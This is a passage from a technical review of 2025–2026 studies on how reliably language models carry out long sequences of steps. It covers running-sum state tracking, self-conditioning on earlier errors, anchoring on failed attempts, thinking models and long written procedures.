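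State tracking does not fully explain the errors, because the full task is harder than its parts would suggest. If lookup almost never failed, addition to the running total failed occasionally, and the two kinds of failure were independent, adding lookup to the running sum should make almost no difference. Instead, accuracy declined much faster. The team interprets this as a difficulty with looking up a value and updating the total at the same time. A model that must answer immediately has to find the value, find the old total and combine them before it writes the first digit, without writing down any intermediate result.

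The comparison also does not isolate the difficulty of carrying a running total. In the two tasks without one, the models made very few mistakes, so later answers had very few earlier mistakes to build on. In the other two, errors accumulated in the visible history, and some of the decline may come from their effect on the model.

### Other tests of carried values

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) supports part of this account and complicates the rest. Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals, add two integers, copy a random token, and flag the code if it had already seen it. The model's own answers stayed in the conversation, and Serval scored each part of every answer separately.

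The additions and codes, which needed nothing from earlier messages, went wrong on fewer than 1% of steps. This low error rate agrees well with the near-perfect results for lookup and addition alone. It may have risen somewhat after step 200, but the data don't establish this.

More surprisingly, the model never got the counter wrong in 20 runs on each of two computers, or 16,000 steps in all, even though it had to carry that value from turn to turn too. Carrying a value forward is evidently not hard in itself for a model of this size. Serval sees no contradiction between this and the running sum result, since the counter only goes up by one, while the sum requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each time. The model could produce the counter by continuing an obvious pattern. Together, the two results suggest that state tracking becomes error-prone when updating the value takes some computation.

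When Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both computers, while any effect on the additions was too small to detect. He also tried adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number, so its later totals were wrong, and none of the runs had returned to the true count 16 to 20 steps later.

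A model could in principle recount the records from the start, just as it could add up all the earlier keys. This test suggests that it instead carries forward whatever number it last wrote. When each message began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder of the true count and in none when a reminder followed the text. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, 19 runs failed. The experimenter's program supplied the true count, so the result doesn't show how a model could keep its own state correct.

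Serval also tested the other Qwen3 sizes. Past step 173, models made their first mistake in recognising repeated codes at a rate of about 1.3% per step at 8 billion parameters, 0.16% at 14 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion, although the difference between the last two was not statistically reliable. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs at 4 billion parameters, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in 2 at 32 billion. Larger models generally did better, as in the running-sum task, but not on every component. All these runs used compressed versions of the models and a single kind of task in French, so they are a related test rather than an exact replication.

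Two other studies from 2026 remove arithmetic as a possible cause. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code called a digest. This took 196 tool calls in a fixed order. The tools did the arithmetic exactly, and the model had to copy four large numbers from each call into the right places in the next. Through one provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests were correct.

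This result is better described as an example of the compounding-error formula with a high step accuracy than as evidence against the formula's pessimism, which is how Pai and Xian present it. A 62% success rate over 196 calls corresponds to about 99.75% per call. That rate excludes 71 runs through the same provider that never produced a digest because the model looped, the model stopped early, or the researchers aborted the run during development. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, or about 99.2% per call. Both per-call figures are well above what Qwen3-32B achieved on the running sum, but gpt-oss-120b is a thinking model and kept its earlier reasoning in the context.

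The tools in these runs were exact, so errors could come only from how the model handled the four numbers or kept track of its place in the procedure. The most common new error occurred in the step that moves each number to its next position. In another version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the tools. Correcting all of the second copy's arithmetic mistakes did not fix a run in which the first copy had passed on a wrong number.

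Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, used a sum in which each step combined a new number with two earlier results, and they controlled which earlier results the model could still see. In all 27 trials with restricted memory, the first error came at the first step that needed a missing result. In one run of 64 steps, the model made errors at 45 steps, but none were independent arithmetic errors. An input was missing at 19 of those 45 steps, and at the other 26 the model correctly combined inputs that were already wrong.

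This evidence applies only indirectly to the running-sum task, because Mehrotra and colleagues hid the earlier results, whereas here the model can always see the last total. Their experiment confirms that later steps can be correct while the answers are wrong, but it doesn't explain why a model would mishandle a total it can see.

### What the task leaves out

Sinha and colleagues (ICLR 2026) say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for executing long tasks in the real world. Their task is synthetic and offers the model only one kind of action. An agent on a real website may have dozens of possible actions, some much harder than others, and its plan determines which ones it must perform.

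The running sum also has only one correct path. In most practical work, several plans lead to a good result, so a model may depart from the plan it was given and still be right. Scoring it against that plan would count harmless departures as errors. When mistakes are easy to undo, an agent that notices and repairs them can also complete much longer tasks than its step accuracy would suggest, but the running sum's scoring cannot reflect this.

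The horizon of 15 turns was also measured on a 2025 model that had to answer without any written reasoning, and Sinha and colleagues say that training on the task itself might change their results. The figure therefore doesn't establish a limit on what language models can do.

Whether the ability is "necessary" is also debatable, since a spreadsheet would keep the sum without error. The team answers that programs can't take over every kind of step, and that even calling the right tools requires reliable execution. The MD5 runs support the second point. The tools never made a mistake, but many runs still failed because the model passed them the wrong numbers.

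## What happens when a model sees its own mistakes

Step accuracy fell during the running-sum task even though every turn required the same kind of lookup and addition. Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at a task they repeat, and they considered two explanations for the decline. The first is long-context degradation, a loss of accuracy as the input grows longer, regardless of its content. The second is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

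An ordinary run can't separate these causes, because the conversation gets longer and collects errors at the same time.

### Replacing the model's past answers

Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by replacing the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share would be wrong. At an error rate of 50%, for example, about 50 of the 99 earlier totals were wrong. The model then answered turn 100. As before, the score depended only on whether that answer correctly updated the previous total.

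If all the past answers are correct, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 can't come from earlier mistakes, so the most likely cause is the length of the history. Every version of the history has the same number of turns, so length can't explain a further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong answers rises.

In the experiment, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history, though the larger models lost less accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the rate of errors injected into the history rose.

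Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 are much larger non-thinking models, with 235 billion to about a trillion parameters. They were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so increasing model size had mostly fixed the decline in accuracy over long tasks, at least up to that point. But they too got steadily worse as the injected error rate rose.

In the caption to these results, the team makes the stronger claim that larger models self-condition more, which is harder to establish. A model that starts near 100% has more room to fall than one that long contexts have already weakened, so a steeper drop does not by itself mean that the larger model is more susceptible. The team's claim in the text, that size doesn't remove the effect, is safer.

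The experiment also doesn't show that the mistakes have to be the model's own. A program wrote them and the conversation presented them as the model's answers, so they may not resemble mistakes the model would have made. The team did not present the same wrong totals as someone else's work for comparison.

### Possible explanations

Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from training models to predict text, because the most likely continuation of a conversation full of wrong totals may be another wrong total. The same tendency lets a model learn a new task from a few good examples in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning, which the running-sum prompt relies on. Larger models are better at in-context learning, which would explain why increasing model size does not prevent self-conditioning.

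This account fits the results, but the injected-error experiment doesn't test it. A model might instead draw on several earlier totals when it computes the next one. Wrong totals would then cause further errors even if the model had no tendency to imitate errors. Telling these explanations apart would require looking inside the model or changing its training.

With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every injected error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. The team offers two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever text is in its context. The experimenters also removed the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made it handle each turn more independently.

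They did not test these reasons separately, for instance by leaving the earlier reasoning in a thinking model's context. They did read the models' reasoning and report that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models presumably still used the last total and ignored only the older ones, since the scoring counts even the true sum as wrong if it doesn't follow from the previous total.

### Repairs in the running-sum task

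Sinha and colleagues tested whether hiding old mistakes from a model helps it avoid new ones. They ran Gemma3-12B with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The model kept its total correct for longer when the window was smaller. The window can't repair a total that is already wrong, but it removes older errors that might cause new ones.

A smaller window also shortens the input, so the improvement may come partly from models performing better on shorter inputs. The method works here because the next total depends only on the last total and the new key. It would fail on a task such as Serval's ledger, where the model had to recognise a code it first saw many turns earlier.

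Asking the model to check itself worked less well. At each turn, the team told the model to verify its last total, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before processing the new key. Gemma3 models with chain of thought did better in the early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes because they made arithmetic errors in the recalculation. Such errors are unsurprising, because adding up dozens of earlier values is itself a long execution task.

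Chain of thought did not remove self-conditioning either. This was hard to test fairly. Changing only the final answers would leave correct reasoning next to wrong totals, and the model might react to the contradiction. The team therefore also generated the reasoning in the history with a program, and the Gemma3 models still got worse as the error rate rose. The team treats this result with caution because written reasoning can go wrong at the lookup or at the addition, and they could not control every combination.

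The result still makes it unlikely that writing out intermediate work is enough to protect a model from its own earlier mistakes. It does not show what protected the Qwen3 models, because they differed from the Gemma3 models in family and training and also could not see their earlier reasoning.

### Wrong answers to the same question

In the running-sum task, the history never contains a ready-made answer to the next turn. But in many practical settings, a model that has failed tries the same problem again with its failed attempt still in the conversation, so it can go wrong by repeating that attempt.

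Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested this with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They inserted a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a user's suggestion, and asked the question again without telling the model that the answer was wrong.

Wrong replies attributed to the three large models lowered their accuracy by an average of 37% on spatial reasoning problems and 36% on coding. Wrong suggestions from the user lowered it by 39% and 45%, so the harm in these tasks was not limited to mistakes the model appeared to have made itself. For coding, each model was tested on 50 problems it had failed on its first try, so the coding figures are weak evidence about problems it usually solves easily.

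Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, three of the small models did worse as earlier mistakes accumulated, losing between 10% and 42% of their performance after one mistake and between 24% and 62% after five.

The models were largely copying the injected wrong answers. When Gemma2-9B chose a wrong option on a set of hard science questions, it chose the injected one 70% of the time after two repetitions and 99% after ten. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing among them would have matched the injected one about a third of the time. In the running-sum task, by contrast, models made new errors on steps whose answers appeared nowhere in the history.

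Nam and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning protects a model from the effect of earlier mistakes. They trained small models with rewards for correct answers, either on ordinary prompts or on prompts that already contained a mistake. On a social reasoning benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B scored 40% after seeing three earlier mistakes. Training on ordinary prompts raised this to 48.5%, and training on prompts containing a mistake raised it to 69%.

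Rewarding correct answers was much less effective when the training prompts contained no errors. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason at length. The training also did not reliably make the models better at correcting their own mistakes over successive live attempts.

### Failed attempts that the model really made

An injected mistake may be less natural than a real one. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used programs the model had written itself. Verma gave 378 short coding tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and allowed up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.

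| Model size | Solved without seeing the failed program | Solved after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | −6.1 points |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | −6.9 points |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | −1.8 points |

The difference at 7 billion parameters was not statistically significant. Adding the test output, including the failing input and the expected result, made no detectable difference compared with the bare notice at any size. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which the model makes small edits to its failed program when it should start again. When the model could see its own program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, depending on the model and condition, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not.

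A task counts as solved if any attempt passes, so the scoring favours varied attempts. A model that keeps submitting almost the same program gains little from its retries, even if each program is no worse than a fresh one. The experiment therefore shows that seeing a failed attempt makes retries less useful, which is a weaker finding than a fall in accuracy on new steps would be.

Verma also placed solutions to other tasks in the prompt and found no significant effect. He concludes that the model's own failure causes the harm, rather than the extra text. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because the other solutions were correct as well as unrelated, and he measured their effect on a single attempt rather than over eight retries.

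Across six model configurations from two families, the penalty was smaller for models that solved more tasks at the first attempt. This seems to conflict with the running-sum result, in which larger models remained vulnerable, but success depends on different things in the two tasks. A stronger model's failed program may need only a small correction, so staying close to it does less harm.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) looked more closely at what in the history causes models to repeat mistakes. It tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each test measured how likely the model was to write a particular tool call that would fail, both before the failure and after the history included the call and its error message.

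The record made the failed call more likely. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none. Almost all of those copies came from the three SmolLM2 models, and two of the other three models never produced one.

Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of the call's wording from the effect of being told it had failed. The call's presence alone accounted for 83% of the increase in the probability that the model would repeat it. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls left that probability about the same, but replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed most of the effect.

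Deleting failed steps from the history made Qwen2.5-0.5B more likely to repeat them. When the model worked through 24 tasks by itself, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. With failed steps deleted, the figure rose to 80%. The model always chose the most likely token, so the same input produced the same call.

Removing a mistake from the context can help only if something else makes the next attempt different. Verma's models did better without their failed programs in the context because he sampled retries at a temperature of 0.8, which let an unchanged prompt produce different programs. In the running-sum task, a sliding window avoids repeating the same input because each turn brings a new key.

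### Mistakes that have changed something else

In the injected-error experiment, the running total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the text also corrects the state of the task. But an agent may have mistakenly changed a database or sent a message, and editing the conversation does not undo that. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They argue that because the experiment has no environment behind the history, it cannot separate the effects of what a model reads about its actions from the effects of the actions themselves.

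Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to find the values that fill a grid, such as a weekly plan. They took 319 saved points at which an agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from each. The wrong value stayed in the grid, but the history came in four versions. The table shows the share of the next few unfinished squares, usually three, that held the right value at the end.

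| History given to the model | Squares right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original plus a note identifying the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The models did worse when the history looked clean than when it showed the mistake, even though the clean-looking history contained the correct value. They may have treated the square as finished and not returned to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because more of the loss was on the other squares. Pakhomov and colleagues have not established the mechanism.

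Besides differing in truthfulness from the rewritten history, the helpful note came as a user's message and made clear that work remained. A 24-step limit cut off 71% of the runs, but the note already had an advantage over the rewriting after six steps, when nearly all runs were still going.

Their second experiment varied the environment as well. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, they stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They either kept the change or undid it, and independently showed the next model a success or failure message. When the change had been undone, a false success message lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28%. When the change had been kept, a true success message raised it from 38% to 49%. The messages differed in content as well as truth, since only the failure message said explicitly that no data had changed.

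These results don't refute self-conditioning, because Pakhomov and colleagues did not vary the number of mistakes in the history and so did not measure whether visible mistakes lead to new ones. Most of the models also continued work that another model had begun. The paper's objection is stronger against the remedy of cleaning the history. In the running-sum task, an error-free history gives the model a correct total to build on, whereas in AgentCE-Bench the cleaned history was false. An agent could be harmed both by seeing old errors and by losing the record of an error it still has to fix.

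### Whether thinking models are immune

Sinha and colleagues conclude that thinking fixes self-conditioning. The best test of whether this holds outside the running-sum task is *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They gave 11 reasoning models mathematics, science and coding problems, as well as puzzles. The prompt contained either the problem alone or the problem plus one or two wrong solutions, with instructions to check each solution before answering.

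The drafts were real mistakes by three of the stronger open-weight models on each task, taken from problems that those models solved only some of the time. The table averages the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 60 problems in all and 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
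| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Thinking models are not generally immune to wrong drafts. Those from the Qwen3 family were the ones that stayed stable in the running-sum task, but here a single wrong draft lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 16 points. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the same model fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft and to 25% with two. That test used 653 puzzles, so a small sample does not explain the drop.

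GPT-5 and the Gemini models lost far less. Drops of two or three points on only 60 problems are weak evidence of any effect, and GPT-5 did slightly better with one wrong draft on one of the four sets. Cheng and colleagues tested these models only on mathematics, and the drafts came from weaker models, whose mistakes may have been easy for GPT-5 and the Gemini models to spot.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models that did worse on spatial reasoning when Nam and colleagues put wrong answers in its history. They limited it to 2,048 thinking tokens, repeated the wrong answer and did not ask it to check anything. Any of these could explain why it was more vulnerable in their test.

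Recognising the mistake does not always help. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy usually remained well below its original level even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In runs where the model had correctly rejected the draft, OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered much of their original accuracy and sometimes exceeded it, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly.

On the Game of 24, the solutions models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were also closer in structure to that draft than solutions written without one were. The models seem to have kept part of the draft's approach, and some did so even after rejecting its answer.

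The same problem appeared when GPT-OSS-20B tried to improve its own previous solution over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell, while taking a majority vote over independent solutions steadily raised it. Cheng and colleagues then trained the model to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. Its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one set of competition problems, still below the 51.9% it had reached with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

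The tasks probably produce different results because they differ in how much the model has to engage with the old mistake. In the running sum, only the last of the previous answers matters for the next step, so a thinking model can ignore the others. In the tests with drafts, the mistake is a proposed answer to the question the model is working on, and the instructions require the model to study it. Removing the model's earlier reasoning doesn't help there, because the wrong solution is part of the new prompt.

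## How many steps a model can execute in one answer

When an experimenter supplies every step at once and asks for a single result, the model has no earlier answers to mislead it. People often use models this way. Two experiments of this kind seem to contradict each other. In one, GPT-5 added up more than 2,000 numbers and was usually right. In the other, 15 models got an average of only 20% of 95-step procedures right.

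### A running sum in one answer

Sinha and colleagues kept the dictionary from their turn-by-turn task but gave the model one list of keys and asked for the total of the corresponding values. They used binary search to find the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time.

Without written reasoning, even the largest models could sum no more than about six keys. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could sum more than 100 keys. The table shows the results for four thinking models from 2025, including GPT-5.

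| Model | Keys summed correctly at least 80% of the time | Implied error rate per key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

The last column gives the error rate e that solves (1 − e)^K = 0.8, where K is the number of keys, so e ≈ 0.22/K. The calculation again assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate, and are never repaired. Thinking models can check their work before they answer, so these rates include only the mistakes that remained in the final total.

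To save money, the team ran frontier models on only 20 to 50 samples. With 20 samples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which is too large to separate Claude 4 Sonnet from Grok 4. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for GPT-5's lead. If Claude had shared GPT-5's error rate, it would have correctly summed about 96% of lists of around 440 keys, and scored below 80% on 20 such lists less than once in 500 tries.

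Thinking models could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer. For GPT-5's 2,176 keys, that is about 15 tokens per key, enough to write down a value and a new total but little else. Sinha and colleagues say they made sure the limits were sufficient, but a model that wrote 75 tokens per key would have run out of space at about 430 keys, however accurate it was. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how concisely each model works.

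The number of keys a model can sum in one answer also doesn't show how well it would sum the same keys spread over many turns. When the team kept the total number of steps fixed and varied the number of keys per turn, no setting was best for every model. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns. Gemma3-12B did best at the two extremes and failed badly in between, where the number of turns and the number of keys per turn were both fairly high.

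### Sums and matrix products

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a single-answer sum is an imperfect test of long execution, because the additions do not have to happen one after another. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their total, and theorists have shown that a circuit of fixed depth can add a list of any length. Such a circuit uses threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and it handles longer lists by growing wider instead of deeper. A language model also has a fixed number of layers, so it could in principle learn to add a long list in a single pass, without writing out any steps.

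The models tested were nowhere near using this shortcut, since they failed beyond six keys. But a future model might learn it and score very high without being any better at carrying out steps in sequence. A thinking model could already use part of the shortcut by adding several numbers at a time in its reasoning, in which case GPT-5 would have handled its 2,176 keys in fewer than 2,176 successive operations. The turn-by-turn version avoids the problem because the model doesn't see the next key until it has answered.

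The team therefore built a second version in which each key stands for a 2 × 2 matrix, a square of four whole numbers from −9 to 9, and the model has to multiply the matrices in the order given. Changing the order can change the product. In the prompt's examples, "beta" is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and "gamma" has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Beta times gamma has rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), but gamma times beta has rows (2, 1) and (2, 2). Long products of this kind belong to a class of problems that computer scientists generally believe is larger than the class fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve.

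Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Chain of thought and thinking both improved the results substantially, as they did with addition, so the benefit of writing out the work does not depend on properties specific to that task.

The matrix task is still not fully sequential. A model can multiply neighbouring pairs first and then multiply the results in the same way, so 64 matrices need only six rounds of multiplication. Each step is also harder than the last, because the numbers in the product grow about sixfold with every matrix and have around eight digits after ten matrices. A limit measured in matrices therefore can't be converted into a constant error rate per step.

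*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested models on a task with no arithmetic. The models received a complete list of rules such as "from cat, on action red, go to desk", a starting word, and the actions to apply. With four possible states and five possible actions, performance collapsed when models had to apply two actions in one turn and answer directly. It largely recovered when they could reason in writing, which let them record the state they had reached after the first action.

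Applying a single rule could also be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 100% over 50 steps with 40 states and two actions per state, but fell to about 50% with two states and 40 actions per state, even though both versions had 80 rules. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 very similar ones. If so, the number of steps a model can execute depends on how easily it confuses instructions, as well as on how much it has to remember.

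### Written procedures of 5 to 95 steps

In the second large experiment, the model gets a written procedure instead of a list of keys. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, generated 55,000 examples, each with two input numbers, x and y, and between 5 and 95 arithmetic steps. Each step names an operation and the two earlier values it applies to. The table shows one of their 5-step procedures, with x = 8 and y = 7.

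| Step | Instruction | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | S1 = x and S2 = y | 8 and 7 |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 15 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 4 | S6 = S4 − S2 | 1 |
| 5 | S7 = S2 + S5 | 8 |

The model has to return S7. Like the running sum, the procedure requires no planning, but the model must keep several values available at once. For example, step 5 uses the result of step 3.

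The 15 models had open weights and ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Their average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures. Accuracy fell by a further 23.85 percentage points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one.

That second figure may understate how hard it is to retrieve older values. When a step can use any of several earlier values, some results are never used later. In the example above, a model could get step 4 wrong or skip it and still return 8. Procedures that use older values can therefore contain fewer steps that affect the answer.

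The averages also do not follow the compounding-error formula. An accuracy of 63% over 5 steps corresponds to about 91% per step, and at that rate only about one 95-step procedure in 6,500 would succeed, but one in five did. The likely reason is again a mix of easy and hard cases. Some models can execute some procedures at almost any length, while other combinations of model and procedure fail even at 5 steps, for reasons that can have little to do with length.

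### Missing answers, early answers and skipped steps

Many of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong calculations. The prompt told models to put the result between two answer tags, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by 24.63 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. Panda and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, which explains part of the decline in accuracy. But even if every 5-step output had contained an answer, accuracy among the answered examples would still have fallen from 63% to about 27%.

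Some models answered before showing any work. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave its result at the start of the visible output, without writing out the steps. It may still have worked through them, because it writes its reasoning in a separate channel, as Pai and Xian explain in their work with the same model. The prompt also contained conflicting instructions, asking for every intermediate value and then requiring the output to contain only the tagged answer.

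Other models left out steps. Panda and colleagues counted the numbered steps in each output and compared the total with the procedure's length. As the procedure grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with the right number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 54 points for Qwen3-4B, but only 2.7 points for gpt-oss-120b. The count depends on models labelling their steps in a particular way, so a model that changes its layout in long answers may appear to skip steps it carried out.

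Pai and Xian found clearer evidence of skipping in the MD5 task, where a program logged every call. In seven long runs, gpt-oss-120b went straight from round 39 to round 48 of 64 and then finished without going back. None of the successful runs contained this gap. Rounds 40 to 47 are the second half of a stretch in which every round uses the same formula. The model found individual rounds easy, but it may have lost track of which ones it had done because they were nearly identical.

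Panda and colleagues also report that models almost never corrected a wrong first answer. Counting a correct answer anywhere in the output, rather than only the first answer, raised average accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points. In one example, Mistral-7B first answered 12 for the procedure in the table, then worked through all five steps correctly to get 8, but ended by repeating 12.

This is limited evidence about self-correction. The prompt asks for a single answer, and a model that gives only one can't improve its score with a second. A thinking model that catches a mistake in its reasoning before it answers also isn't counted as having recovered. The result shows that models rarely replace an answer once they have given it, but gives little indication of how often they repair a step along the way.

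### Why the two results differ

The 15 models included no closed frontier models such as GPT-5, and some of them did badly at every length. Overall, gpt-oss-120b scored 60% on the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 scored about 56%, and Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 2% or less. Averages that include the last two understate what a good open-weight model can do.

At least one of Olmo's errors seems to have come from the prompt's formatting instructions. Olmo answered 42 on the procedure in the table, which is the sample answer in those instructions. Panda and colleagues also print a trace in which Olmo executes the same procedure correctly and gets 8. A score near zero from such a model therefore doesn't establish that it can't execute five steps of arithmetic.

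Differences between the models can't account for everything, because gpt-oss-120b appears to do much better on sums than on procedures. An informal blog post, *AI Hedonic Treadmill*, reports a rerun of the turn-by-turn running sum with chain of thought, in which gpt-oss-120b got 49% of 500-step runs entirely right. At a constant error rate, it would get about 87% of 95-step runs entirely right, well above its 60% average on procedures of up to 95 steps. The comparison is rough, and the blogger suspected a problem with the service that ran the models, but it suggests that the type of step matters a great deal.

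The difference in arithmetic supports this, since the running sum only requires adding small whole numbers, whereas Panda and colleagues also use decimals, multiplication and division. Average accuracy was 34.74 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and mixing operations in one procedure lowered it by 22.06 points compared with using a single operation.

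The largest multiplication answer has 191 digits, and the median is about 6 × 10^31. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference to three decimal places, so a model must get every digit of these large numbers right. With decimal inputs, even perfect multiplication might be marked wrong, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits and the reference program's rounding errors build up over many steps.

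Rounding can also make an answer wrong when the numbers are small. Suppose a step divides 1 by 3 and the model writes 0.333. If the next step multiplies by 300, the model gets 99.9 instead of 100, even though it followed the instructions in the right order. The running sum does not have this problem because every intermediate result is a whole number that the model can write exactly.

Panda and colleagues argue that numerical difficulty cannot explain the whole decline. Accuracy fell with length in every input range, and it differed by only 2.26 points on average between whole numbers and decimals. Models also did not consistently fail on the examples with the largest answers. Length therefore probably has an effect of its own, but the headline fall from 63% to 20% does not isolate that effect.

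Output limits were similar in the two experiments and probably matter less. Panda and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and reran any model that reached the limit without a correct answer, using the longest context it supported. The two papers also report different quantities. Sinha and colleagues give the length at which a single model still succeeds 80% of the time, while Panda and colleagues average over many models and types of procedure at each length. This average can be low even when the best model, given suitable steps, could continue for much longer.

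### Tracing short programs

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, avoids most of the numerical problems and checks every step. Models receive small Python programs and must write an execution trace, listing the number of each line as it runs and any variable that has changed. The programs use only addition, subtraction and equality tests, because models were unreliable at operations such as multiplication. The prompt includes four worked traces of the same program with other inputs.

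The team tested 20 models on four groups of traces, which averaged 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. The table shows the share of traces that were correct from beginning to end, averaged over the four groups.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.1% | 86.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | 92.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | not tested |
| QwQ-32B | 86.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | no thinking mode | 76.4% |
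| Llama 3.1 405B | no thinking mode | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no thinking mode | 6.5% |

These models are older than GPT-5, and several are older than most of the models in Panda and colleagues' study, but the best of them traced programs of over 100 steps with few failures. Easier arithmetic and the worked traces probably both helped. Accuracy fell even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Sun and colleagues replaced the worked traces with traces of other programs.

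Claude could complete long traces without thinking, because the trace itself records every intermediate state. Models that had to answer a running sum directly, with no such record, failed after about six keys. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing the state down, and separate reasoning adds to it. QwQ's much larger loss doesn't show how much thinking helps in general, because the team made the model skip the reasoning it was trained to produce. Its score fell below the 50.4% of Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size.

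Every model was still less accurate on longer traces. QwQ got more than 95% of the shortest traces right and 82% of the longest. The longest traces averaged 246 steps, so 82% accuracy corresponds to roughly one error in 1,240 steps. This error rate is between those of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the single-answer sum.

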